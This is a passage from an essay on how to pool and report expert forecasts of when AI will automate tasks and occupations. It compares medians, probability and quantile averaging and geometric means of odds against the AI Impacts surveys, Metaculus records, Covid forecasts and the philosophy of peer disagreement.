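The average rises a little each time someone's date passes. The median stays at 2% until the sixth person's date, in 2110, and then jumps to 98%, even though five of the eleven still think the event is very unlikely to have happened by then. The average does not reach 80% until nine of the eleven dates have passed. The original method could produce an 80% date of 2843 for occupations because the average cannot reach 80% if more than a fifth of respondents stay close to 0%, however certain everyone else is.

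For a group this divided, the median makes the pooled forecast look much more confident than the group is. The average still reflects the sceptics' views, but its late dates depend almost entirely on them. Neither curve resembles the views of many respondents.

### The narrow band and the wide range

The published graphs show a narrow band around the average curve, labelled as a 95% confidence interval. The band shows how much the organisers estimated the average would vary if they drew other samples of the same size from the same population. It does not show the range containing 95% of researchers' forecasts.

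Suppose 850 people answer a question and their probabilities have a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. The 95% band for the average extends only about 2.4 points either side. With four times as many people, the band would be half as wide, even if they disagreed just as much. Grace and colleagues warn that their band was thinner in 2023 than in 2022 because the larger sample made the average more precise, and that respondents' views had not converged.

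Adamczewski shades the middle half of the individual curves because a band containing 95% of them would cover almost the whole graph. On his merged curve, the middle half of respondents gave full automation a probability of between 1% and 60% by 2048, and between 25% and 100% by 2103.

Some of that range comes from wording, since the merged answers include both definitions and both formats. But people also differed widely when they answered exactly the same question. When researchers estimated the chance that machines could do all tasks within 20 years, the middle 70% of answers ran from 4% to 75%. The range therefore seems to reflect some disagreement, even if researchers' opinions are also unstable.

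The researchers seem to have underestimated this. When the organisers asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

The confidence band also leaves out the effect of the question's wording. A larger sample would estimate the average answer to each question more precisely, but it would not remove the difference between formats. In 2023, after fitting and averaging, the answers for all tasks were 17 years away in one format and 34 in the other.

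### How to report such a survey

Adamczewski recommends against reducing the result to a 50% date where possible. A short report should give two points on the pooled curve, for example that full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. A longer one should add how widely the respondents differed at each date. If even two points are too many, he would say that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

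Two points are better than one because they show that the forecast covers decades, but they still depend on the analyst's choices. The original method gives 2031 and 2110 for all tasks, and a reader who sees only one pair would not know that the other exists. The shortest version also omits the 40% chance that the date falls outside the range.

He argues for merging the two definitions on the grounds that readers will remember only one number anyway. Among the first twenty articles he found citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for tasks or occupations. Six gave only the tasks date, and one gave both. The sample is small, but it suggests that many readers saw the tasks date without learning that the date from a similar question was 69 years later.

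One argument against merging is that the gap is important evidence that the answers are fragile, and a merged date hides it. The merged date also depends on the weights. Equal weights are reasonable, but more people had answered the tasks question, and counting every answer once would have given an earlier date. Adamczewski replies that the organisers had already merged the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which also differed a lot. It would be consistent to merge both or neither. If space allows, a report could give the merged curve and then the separate dates.

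### Later answers to the same questions

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, with a summary titled *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which they analysed 1,580. The 50% dates in the four surveys were:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
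|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Minor changes to the analysts' code and data cleaning also moved the 2022 survey's date for tasks, from the 2059 they originally reported to 2060.

Changes over time are easier to interpret than the dates themselves, provided the questions stay the same. The fixed-years format presumably produced later dates in both 2022 and 2023, so it can't explain why the tasks date moved thirteen years earlier. In 2023, even the fixed-years answers alone put the 50% date 34 years away, sooner than the 37 years from both formats together in 2022. The organisers invited authors from four more conferences and journals in 2023, but the answers from authors at the original two were very similar to those of the full sample.

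The 2024 dates are also already old. The organisers thought researchers at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws from. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that AI had progressed faster over the previous 18 months than AI experts had forecast.

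### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more frequent survey, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Every month, the institute questions experts, members of the public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 question about AGI asked for the chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and for the date if they did. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The definition allowed the system to cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

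This target is in several ways easier than the one in the AI Impacts survey. It leaves out physical work and a tenth of the other tasks, and the machine doesn't have to be cheaper than a person. Yet the experts' median date was 2050, even assuming the panel would agree before 2100, while AI Impacts' respondents, answering more than a year earlier, had given 2042 for every task. The panel's question is stricter in requiring a system on the market that most panelists recognise as AGI, and the panel includes economists and policy specialists as well as AI researchers. Respondents were not randomly assigned to the two surveys, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference comes from the wording and how much from the people.

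The institute's pooling method depends on the question. For the AGI date it reports medians, such as 2047 for the superforecasters. For AI's importance by 2040 it averages the probabilities that panelists give to each level of a ten-point scale. On average, experts gave 35% to level 8 (a technology of the century, such as electricity), 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. Averages suit this kind of question because, unlike medians, they always add up to 100%.

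On the same assumption, experts also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures describe how uncertain the pooled forecast is about the date. They do not mean that half of the experts had median dates in that range, and those medians could be much closer together or further apart.

The importance question better shows how much panelists differ. Among experts who answered in both years, 53% considered level 8 the most likely in 2026, up from 38% in 2025, but almost half still favoured another level. The groups also differed on when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

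The wording of one of the panel's earlier questions caused a dispute. The question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would say that each description matched reality best. The institute first reported the average answers as probabilities, including 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow. But someone can be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and still think there is almost no chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticised both the question and how the institute had presented the answers. The institute then changed its report to describe the answers as predicted shares of the panel.

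The same critic noted that in the institute's 2023 survey on existential risk, changing the wording moved people's estimates by a factor of 750,000. Grace and colleagues also mention a result of this size, and add that the estimates were much lower when people had first seen example odds for other unlikely events.

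## Which way of pooling has been more accurate

The 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a 50% date of 2047, 2073 or 2110, depending on how analysts pooled the answers. Nobody can check these dates yet, but researchers have compared pooling rules on other kinds of forecasts whose outcomes are known.

### What counts as accurate

A pooled forecast has a central date, which may be close to the true date or far from it, and a range around that date. If many such forecasts are calibrated, about 80% of events fall inside the 80% ranges. Forecasts are sharp if their ranges are narrow. Suppose half of all proposed technologies of some kind arrive within twenty years. An analyst who gives each of them a 50% chance by year 20 is calibrated but does not distinguish promising technologies from hopeless ones. The usual aim, adopted in *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014), is to make forecasts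 as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

The Brier score combines both qualities for yes-or-no questions. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes 70% can expect 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she says 50% or 90%.

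The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is the score for cumulative curves mentioned earlier, which adds up the squared differences from the ideal curve. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance to exactly four years and a 50% chance to exactly ten, and the event happens after six. Her curve is at 50% from year 4 to year 10, while the ideal curve jumps from 0% to 100% at year 6. The two curves differ by 0.5 throughout those six years, so her score is 6 × 0.5², or 1.5 years. A forecaster who was certain of ten years would score 4, because the CRPS of a single date is its error in years. Metaculus describes the CRPS as the average Brier score of the yes-or-no forecasts contained in the curve, one for each possible deadline.

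A single event says little about which pooling rule is best. Here are the scores, in years, for the five forecasters with medians of 4, 6, 10, 25 and 60 years and a spread of 1:

| Event happens after | Pointwise median | Probability averaging | Quantile averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3.9 | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| 20 years | 5.6 | 6.9 | 5.6 |
| 60 years | 37.6 | 28.3 | 23.0 |

The pointwise median has the earliest central date and does best if the event comes early, while quantile averaging has the latest and does best if it comes late. A fair comparison therefore needs many events, though a few very late ones can still dominate an average score measured in years.

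### Averaging probabilities or dates

Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) proved in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* that quantile averaging gives the same mean as probability averaging but a smaller variance. They also proved, as Taylor and Meng summarise, that quantile averaging gives a narrower range around the median at every level of confidence if the forecasters' curves have the same width and the same symmetric, single-peaked shape, and their centres lie symmetrically around the average.

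These results show that the quantile average is sharper, but a sharper forecast is only better if it is still wide enough. Suppose two forecasters each estimate a date with an independent error that has a standard deviation of ten years. The average of their two dates has an error with a standard deviation of about seven years. Whether the pooled curve is too wide or too narrow depends on how much uncertainty the forecasters admit to:

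| Standard deviation each forecaster reports | Actual error of the average date | Quantile average | Probability average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years (calibrated) | 7.1 years | 10 years | about 12.2 years |
| 3 years (overconfident) | 7.1 years | 3 years | about 7.7 years |

If the forecasters are calibrated, both pooled curves are too wide, and the quantile average is closer to the right width. If they are overconfident, the quantile average is as overconfident as their individual forecasts, and its 80% range contains the true date only about 41% of the time. Probability averaging widens the curve when forecasters disagree, which here makes up for most of the uncertainty they left out.

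In practice the results are mixed. Lichtendahl and colleagues tested both rules on economic growth and inflation forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the quantile average did better, even when the probability average was already overconfident. They point out that its shape can make the quantile average the better forecast in such cases. For example, it may have one peak where the probability average has two.

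Taylor and Meng cite several analyses of expert-judgement studies in which, by contrast, probability averaging was noticeably more accurate. In a collection of 49 studies, a statistical test at the 5% level would reject the calibration of the quantile average in 28 and that of the probability average in 2. Chance alone would produce about two or three rejections. For electricity prices, some researchers found that averaging probabilities worked better, and others found that averaging quantiles did. For wave heights, the two methods were about equally accurate.

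The pointwise median is often a reasonable compromise. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora et al., 2013) shows that it is better calibrated than the probability average when the forecasters are independent and well calibrated. The median distribution is still somewhat too wide in that case.

### Tests on yes-or-no questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) compared ways of pooling forecasts from over 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than either the average or the median of the probabilities. An extremized version, which assumes that individual forecasters are underconfident, did best.

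The choice of rule matters less when nobody gives an extreme answer. In a 1978 experiment, David Seaver had eleven groups of four people answer a hundred trivia questions. The average of the probabilities and the geometric mean of the odds performed about equally well, but the individual answers were all between 5% and 95%, where the two rules give similar results.

A later reanalysis covered 847 resolved yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, half of which had at least 78 forecasters. It gave these Brier scores:

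| Rule | More weight on recent forecasts | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.130 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.134 |
| Average of probabilities | 0.122 | 0.138 |

The geometric mean of odds was again the most accurate, but only slightly. With recency weights, the typical gap between forecast and outcome (the square root of the Brier score) was 34 percentage points for the geometric mean of odds and 35 for the average. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved every rule's Brier score by at least 0.013, while the best and worst rules in either column differed by at most 0.008. An organiser would probably gain more from discarding stale forecasts than from changing the pooling rule.

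Two other results from the reanalysis suggest caution about copying the winning rule. Raising the pooled odds to the power of 2.5 slightly improved the recency-weighted Brier score, from 0.116 to 0.115, but clearly worsened the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. The analyst also tried the plain geometric mean of the probabilities of "yes", which is always a little lower than the probability given by the geometric mean of odds. Its Brier score was 0.114, better than any rule in the table. Metaculus users had tended to overestimate the chance of "yes", so a rule that leaned towards "no" may simply have offset their bias. The same rule would do worse with a crowd biased towards "no".

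A date forecast contains many yes-or-no forecasts, such as the probability of the event by 2035 or by 2040, so these tests are relevant to dates. They give some support to the geometric mean of odds, but little evidence of how it would perform in a survey like the one of AI researchers, where many people answered 0% or 100%.

### Tests on Covid forecasts

Forecasts of Covid deaths can be used to compare ways of pooling whole distributions. Throughout the pandemic, dozens of research teams sent weekly forecasts to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which pooled them for the public. The Hub began with quantile averaging, switched to the median in July 2020, and moved to a weighted quantile average in November 2021.

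Taylor and Meng compared pooling rules on the Hub's forecasts for the United States as a whole, the fifty states and the District of Columbia. Each team gave 23 quantiles for the number of deaths one, two, three and four weeks ahead. Taylor and Meng scored 74 weeks of forecasts with a close approximation to the CRPS, measured in deaths. The last column compares each rule with probability averaging, calculated so that the places with the most deaths don't dominate the result.

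| Rule | United States | Average of all 52 series | Improvement on probability averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability averaging | 949 | 52.6 | – |
| Quantile averaging | 897 | 55.5 | −5.0% |
| Median | 914 | 51.5 | 1.9% |
| Averaging at an angle | 903 | 51.5 | 0.8% |

Quantile averaging was the best of these rules for the national total and the worst for the states. The median beat probability averaging for the country and for states with high, medium and low numbers of deaths. It also did at least as well overall as averaging at an angle, even though Taylor and Meng chose the angle each week using all the earlier results. This is encouraging for anyone who must pool forecasts without past results.

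However, when Taylor and Meng gave more weight to teams with better records, the score for probability averaging improved from 52.6 to 50.5 and the score for quantile averaging from 55.5 to 52.5. Leaving out the teams with the highest and lowest forecasts before averaging the probabilities gave 50.7, almost as good as weighting by record.

The most accurate rule can also differ from one part of the curve to another. On the Covid data, quantile averaging was more accurate than probability averaging for the highest quantiles, which describe unusually bad weeks. In *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, Yu, Taylor and Meng found that the relative accuracy of the two rules changes gradually along the curve, and designed a method that shifts from one to the other. A rule that has been accurate for the median date may therefore have a poor record for the 90% date.

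The Covid teams had advantages that forecasters of new technologies lack. They learned the result within weeks and could correct their methods, and the Hub's curators removed clearly unrealistic forecasts. The teams also forecast the number of deaths at a fixed time, not when something would happen.

### Tests on skewed estimates

Lists of dates usually have a long tail of late answers, and people's guesses about large numbers are skewed in much the same way. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions and paid them for accurate answers. These are the results for their first guesses, before they had seen anyone else's:

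| Question | True value | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss population density | 184 | 2,644 | 132 | 130 |
| Length of Swiss–Italian border (km) | 734 | 1,959 | 338 | 300 |
| New immigrants to Zurich | 10,067 | 26,773 | 8,178 | 10,000 |
| Murders in Switzerland, 2006 | 198 | 838 | 174 | 170 |
| Rapes in Switzerland, 2006 | 639 | 1,017 | 285 | 250 |
| Assaults in Switzerland, 2006 | 9,272 | 135,051 | 6,039 | 4,000 |

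The arithmetic mean was too high on every question, and more than fourteen times too high on the one about assaults. It was closer to the truth than an individual's guess in only 21% of cases. On a logarithmic scale, where the average corresponds to the geometric mean, the average was closer in 77% of cases. The geometric mean was closer to the truth than the median on five of the six questions, but often by very little.

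The median was too low on all six questions, in one case by less than 1% and in three by more than half. Taking the median protects against a few absurd answers, but not against an error that most people share. On the question about rapes, the arithmetic mean was closer to the truth than the median, probably because a few very high guesses offset the many low ones.

Kao, Berdahl and colleagues (2018), in *Counteracting estimation bias and social influence to improve the wisdom of crowds*, found a similar pattern with 812 people who guessed the number of objects in a jar. The jars held between 54 and 27,852 objects. The mean was too high for four of the five jars and the median too low for four of them, and neither was consistently more accurate. If J is the true number, the guesses roughly followed a lognormal curve with these values:

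- logarithm of the median = 0.87·ln J + 0.68
- spread = 0.16·ln J − 0.30

For a jar of 10,000 objects, these formulas give a median guess of about 6,000 and a mean of about 11,900. Because the errors were regular, Kao and colleagues could use the formulas in reverse to estimate the true number from the crowd's median or mean. In simulations, these corrected estimates were usually more accurate than the ordinary ones, but working out the corrections took up to about 200 guesses about jars with known contents. To correct technology dates this way, an analyst would need a long record of similar forecasts that had already come true or failed, and would have to assume that forecasters still made the same errors.

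Forecasters of advanced AI also read each other's forecasts, which can make them agree without making them more accurate. When Lorenz and colleagues let students see other people's guesses and revise their own, the guesses moved much closer together, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The students also became more confident. A narrow range of dates among people who follow each other's work is therefore weak evidence that the dates are right.

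Research on ordinary point forecasts has not settled the choice between mean and median either. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reviews studies that favoured the mean, others that favoured the median, and one that found no significant difference. But there is fairly good evidence against the arithmetic mean when answers are strongly skewed.

### A worst-case guarantee for medians

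Song, Wang and Kong (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Quantile Statistics*, asked which rule does best in the worst case, and proved a surprising answer. Suppose the outcome must lie between 0 and 1, and n experts each report a median. The best rule gives the average of their medians a weight of only 1/n and gives the rest to the midpoint of the range:

pooled estimate = ½ + (average median − ½)/n

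With five experts and an average median of 0.2, the pooled estimate is 0.44. No other rule based only on the medians, including taking the middle one, has a better guarantee.

The guarantee concerns regret, which here means the extra squared error compared with a forecaster who has seen every expert's private evidence and knows how it all fits together. Song and colleagues assume that evidence has diminishing returns, so that already having more of it never increases the average value of another expert's evidence. Without this assumption, evidence can be useless until someone combines it. For example, suppose two experts each see one coin toss and the outcome depends on whether the two coins match. Seeing one toss reveals nothing about the outcome, but seeing both reveals it exactly. In such cases no rule has a better guarantee than always answering ½.

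The experts' medians get so little weight because a median can leave out most of what an expert believes. If the outcome can only be 0 or 1, an expert who gives 1 a 51% chance and one who gives it a 99% chance both report a median of 1. The weight falls as experts are added because each new expert may have evidence that the all-knowing forecaster can use but the medians don't reveal. For five experts, the worst-case regret is 0.40 for averaging the medians, 0.25 for ignoring the experts and using the midpoint, and 0.24 for the best rule. If the experts report 80% ranges instead of medians, no rule has a lower worst-case regret than the midpoint.

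This does not carry over directly to open-ended dates, because their range has no midpoint. Our five forecasters' median dates average 21 years. If an analyst assumes the event will happen within 100 years, the rule gives 44 years, but if she assumes 1,000, it gives 404. The result depends mostly on a limit that none of the forecasters chose. The rule also cannot account for the possibility that the event never happens.

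Squared error is also a doubtful target for dates, because it favours the mean, which may not exist. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that is best in the worst case may be poor in ordinary ones, and they have not tested theirs on real forecasts. Their theorem is still a useful warning that a list of medians can leave out most of the experts' information, even when there are many experts.

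### The record on date questions

Metaculus has published its record on 64 yes-or-no AI questions and 88 AI questions with a number or date as the answer. The community's Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.207, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. For the other questions, Metaculus rescaled each range of possible answers to a length of 1. The community's CRPS was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spread its probability evenly over the range. An even spread is easy to beat, however, because it gives the last decade in a range of dates as much probability as the first.

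Metaculus also tested a more elaborate forecast, which gave more weight to users with good records and then extremized the result. It scored 0.182 on yes-or-no questions, better than the community's median, and 0.103 on the others, slightly worse than the median. The community had been overconfident on the number and date questions where it did worst, and extremizing increased that overconfidence. The published scores do not separate dates from other quantities.

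An earlier analysis of Metaculus's AI questions did look at dates separately, using the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's lifetime. Only 7 of the 41 date questions had resolved. Six of the seven events came before the community's median date, and five of those came before its 25% date. Judging by these seven questions alone, the community seems to have expected AI progress to be much slower than it was.

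But the same pattern would appear even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a calibrated forecaster answers a hundred date questions, each with a median of ten years and a spread of 1. After five years, about 24 of the events will have happened, all at least five years before her median date. An analyst who looks only at resolved questions will conclude that her dates were always too late. After twenty years, about 76 will have happened, two-thirds of them before her median date. The bias disappears only when nearly all the questions have resolved, which could take a century.

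The way around this is to include the unresolved questions and ask how likely the forecaster had thought each event to be by now. In the invented example, she gave each event a 24% chance within five years and 24 of the hundred happened, so her forecasts were exactly right. The analysis of the 41 real questions made the same check:

| Chance the community had given to resolution by then | Questions | Resolved |
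|---|---|---|
| At least 75% | 5 | 2 |
| 50–75% | 2 | 1 |
| 25–50% | 4 | 1 |
| Under 25% | 30 | 3 |

If the forecasts in the first three rows had been calibrated, at least 5.75 of those eleven questions should have resolved on average, but only four had. This suggests the community's dates were slightly too early, the opposite of what the seven resolved questions seemed to show. The evidence is weak, because the numbers are small and one of the unresolved questions in the top row perhaps should have resolved. A single burst of AI progress could also have settled several questions at once.

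The same analysis examined 41 yes-or-no questions about whether a development would happen by a deadline, usually a few months away. The community's probabilities implied that about 17 of the developments would happen, but only 11 did. More recently, Todd found that AI had progressed faster than experts forecast. An analyst who had moved every date later to correct for the earlier overestimate would have made the recent forecasts worse.

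The evidence of overconfidence is stronger. On 16 questions about quantities such as benchmark results, only two outcomes fell within the middle half of the pooled forecast, when about eight should have. If the questions were independent, a calibrated forecast would do this badly only about once in 500 times. Quantile averaging would be risky for a crowd like this because it produces narrower curves.

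None of these analyses compares pooling rules on date questions alone. Even if one did, it could test only the early part of each curve. Of our five forecasters, the second most sceptical has a median of 25 years and gives the event a 5% chance of happening within five years. The most sceptical has a median of 60 years and gives it a 0.6% chance. If the event hasn't happened by then, their Brier scores for that deadline will be about 0.003 and 0.00004. Both scores are excellent, but they are almost no help in judging which median is closer to the truth.

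## When a forecaster's own date should differ from the pooled one

Suppose a forecaster whose median is four years learns that her group's median is ten. She could keep her date, adopt the group's or choose one in between. The right choice depends on what the others know that she doesn't, and on how many of them formed their opinions independently.

### Three dates from one forecaster

A forecaster can have three different dates for the same event. The first is the output of her formal model, if she has built one. The second is her independent view, which allows for the model's errors and omissions but gives no weight to other people's conclusions. The third is her all-things-considered forecast, which also takes those conclusions into account, and she should use this one for her own plans.

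Forecasters don't always use "all-things-considered" this way. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, an all-things-considered forecast is one about what will happen in the world, including adjustments to a model's output. The label alone doesn't show whether the forecaster also deferred to other people.

Lifland's forecasts show how large the adjustments can be. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be flawed or leave out important factors. By January 2026 he was adjusting a newer model's dates in both directions, putting full automation of coding about a year and a half later than the model did and AGI about a year and a half earlier. He thought the model's second stage was too slow because it left out the automation of hardware research and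 of the wider economy.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August 2026, Lifland wrote that his own forecast of 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's December 2028. Three months later he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, in 2027. If the newer forecast is correct, his original adjustment to the model's date made it less accurate. Forecasters often move a model's date later to allow for unknown problems, but a model can also leave out things that speed up progress.

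Brendan Halstead, a co-author of the August update, thought the model's forecast was too confident and widened its distribution. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead lowered these figures to 60% and 80%, partly because some of the input data were rough and partly to allow for unknown obstacles. The adjustment is similar to assuming a roughly one in seven (14%) chance that the model has missed something serious enough to cause a delay beyond 2035, which would give about 60% and 77%.

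Kokotajlo made his adjustment earlier, to one of the model's inputs. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that coding uplift minus one was doubling about every three and a half months. He used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, who both thought the doubling was slower. In the simple model that needs 4.25 doublings, this change moves the result from November 2027 to May 2028. The model's output therefore already reflects some of Lifland's opinion, and averaging it with Lifland's own date counts that opinion twice.

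Kokotajlo also noticed that three ways of calculating the date, based on coding uplift, company revenue and the length of tasks AI can do, gave nearly the same answer, which made him slightly more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent forecasters would be, because he chose the inputs for all three calculations, and the update says its authors may have unconsciously favoured numbers that fitted their existing views.

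### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose three forecasters each have separate, equally good evidence about a date. Ines's evidence points to 10 years, Jonas's to 20 and Karin's to 30. The best pooled estimate is the average, 20 years.

Now suppose they publish in turn and try to be modest. Ines publishes 10. Jonas averages this with his own 20 and publishes 15. Karin averages both published dates with her own 30 and publishes 18.3.

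| | Date from own evidence | Published date | Weight of own evidence in the average published date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 years | 10 years | 67% |
| Jonas | 20 years | 15 years | 22% |
| Karin | 30 years | 18.3 years | 11% |

The average of the published dates is 14.4 years, and their median is 15. Ines's evidence has three times as much influence as Jonas's and six times as much as Karin's, only because she spoke first.

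The published dates also look more reliable than they are. They agree more closely than the original three, with a standard deviation of 4.2 years instead of 10. But if each person's evidence has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 years, the average of the published dates is less accurate, with an error of 7.1 years instead of 5.8.

Deference can also hide disagreement while leaving the median unchanged. Suppose the five forecasters with medians of 4, 6, 10, 25 and 60 years all see the pooled date of 10 years and move halfway towards it on a logarithmic scale. Their dates become 6.3, 7.7, 10, 15.8 and 24.5 years. The latest date goes from fifteen times as far away as the earliest to less than four times as far. A newcomer who saw only the revised dates would think the group was close to a consensus, even though nobody had learned anything about the event.

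Forecasters can avoid this by giving the organisers their independent views and keeping their all-things-considered forecasts for their own decisions. One commenter on Ord's essay does something similar, giving full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. The commenter explained that public forecasts like these are usually somewhat closer to a view formed without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades". Taking other people's opinions into account made the commenter's distribution a little wider and its median later, but it also raised the probability of very early dates.

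Forecasters who work separately can still rely on the same evidence, so their errors can be correlated. If n forecasters have errors of the same size, and every pair of errors has correlation r, their average is only as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.5, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than two.

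In the forecasts of November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all moved to earlier dates within days of METR's report on Anthropic, which they called the biggest single influence on them. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic redacted the most important evidence from the report because it considered the data proprietary. The article also calls the people most worried about AI "a small world" and mentions that two of the most alarmed, Ajeya Cotra of METR and Paul Christiano of OpenAI's board, are married to each other. The new dates may still be right, but if METR's estimate is mistaken, many of them are probably mistaken in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of forecasters suggests.

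### What discussion did to the spread

Forecasters who talk to each other exchange reasons as well as dates. A forecaster who changes her date because of an argument she hadn't considered is better informed than before, but if she changes it only because of someone else's number, she adds nothing to the group's knowledge. Kokotajlo moved to 2028 mostly because of Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about benchmarks. Lifland's median moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, and he recalls that this was at least partly because he had spent a lot of time around people with earlier dates. It is hard to say how much of that change came from their arguments and how much from simply being around them.

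The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, measured what several months of discussion did. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who forecast alone and then in teams, and could win prizes for persuasive written reasons. One question asked when a single AI system would first pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to tell it from a human. Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports how the standard deviation of the forecasters' median dates changed during the tournament:

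| Question | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Date of advanced AI | fell 38% | rose 35% |
| Whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists | fell 42% | rose 207% |

The superforecasters' figures come from about thirty people and suggest real convergence. But only nine AI experts answered the first question and five the second. In a group this small, one person can change the standard deviation a lot. Suppose nine experts have medians of 10, 13, 16, 20, 24, 28, 34, 42 and 55 years. If only the last expert changes, from 55 to 75 years, the standard deviation rises by 36%, though the group's median is still 24 years. The tournament is therefore poor evidence that discussion makes experts disagree more.

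The superforecasters' convergence also doesn't show that they were getting closer to the truth. Their final median was 2060, fourteen years later than the experts' 2046. The tournament also used reciprocal scoring for forecasts about the distant future, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. This is sensible when the answer is decades away, but it may encourage forecasters to think about the group's opinion.

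### Equal weight for equally informed people

Philosophers have argued for two decades about what to do when an epistemic peer, someone as capable and well informed as you, reaches a different conclusion. David Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007) has the best-known example. Two friends who have been right equally often in the past split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 each and the other gets $45. Christensen argues that each should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two as about equally likely.

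The friends should not become confident in $44, which neither of them calculated. For the same reason, forecasters who disagree about a date should average their probabilities rather than pick the date halfway between their own. A forecaster with a median of 4 years who meets a peer with a median of 25 should give each of their distributions half the weight, which leaves her less certain than either was.

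Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement*, also from 2007, gives the rule a more general form. Before learning what you and another person disagree about, you should estimate how likely you are to be right if you disagree. If your estimate is 50%, it should stay at 50% afterwards, unless the circumstances of the disagreement give you a reason to change it. It isn't enough that the other person's answer seems wrong to you, because yours seems wrong to them.

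Elga also explains why this doesn't require people to abandon every controversial opinion. Someone who disagrees with you about one moral question often disagrees about many related ones, so you may never have regarded them as being as reliable as you are on that subject. Likewise, a forecaster who expects AGI soon and a sceptic who expects it in fifty years probably also disagree about whether benchmarks measure useful skills and whether AI can speed up its own development. Each can decide on those grounds that the other is not a peer. This is consistent, but it lets both of them dismiss anyone they disagree with enough. Comparing their records on forecasts that have already resolved would be a fairer test of whether they are peers.

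Thomas Kelly objected to equal weight in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005). He argued that if one person has judged the evidence correctly and the other has not, the first has no duty to move halfway toward the second's view. Suppose one forecaster adds the five-year medians of two stages and gets ten years, while another runs a simulation and gets 12.2. The second forecaster has no reason to settle on eleven, because she can point to the error in adding medians.

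Most disagreements about AI dates don't contain such a clear error. In a later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence*, Kelly accepted that a peer's opinion is itself some evidence, to be weighed with the original evidence. This seems the most useful position for dates. A forecaster should first look for a mistake or a missing fact that explains the gap, and give the other person's date more weight if she can't find one.

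Kokotajlo and Lifland are about as close to peers as this subject offers. They have worked on the same models for years and published their inputs, yet their medians for AGI were about four years apart in April 2026. When a reader of the August update pointed out that the two had not converged, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning. Another reader preferred forecasting groups to keep a variety of views without pressure to conform. Their dates eventually moved closer, at least for a Superhuman AI Researcher, because of METR's report rather than a decision to compromise.

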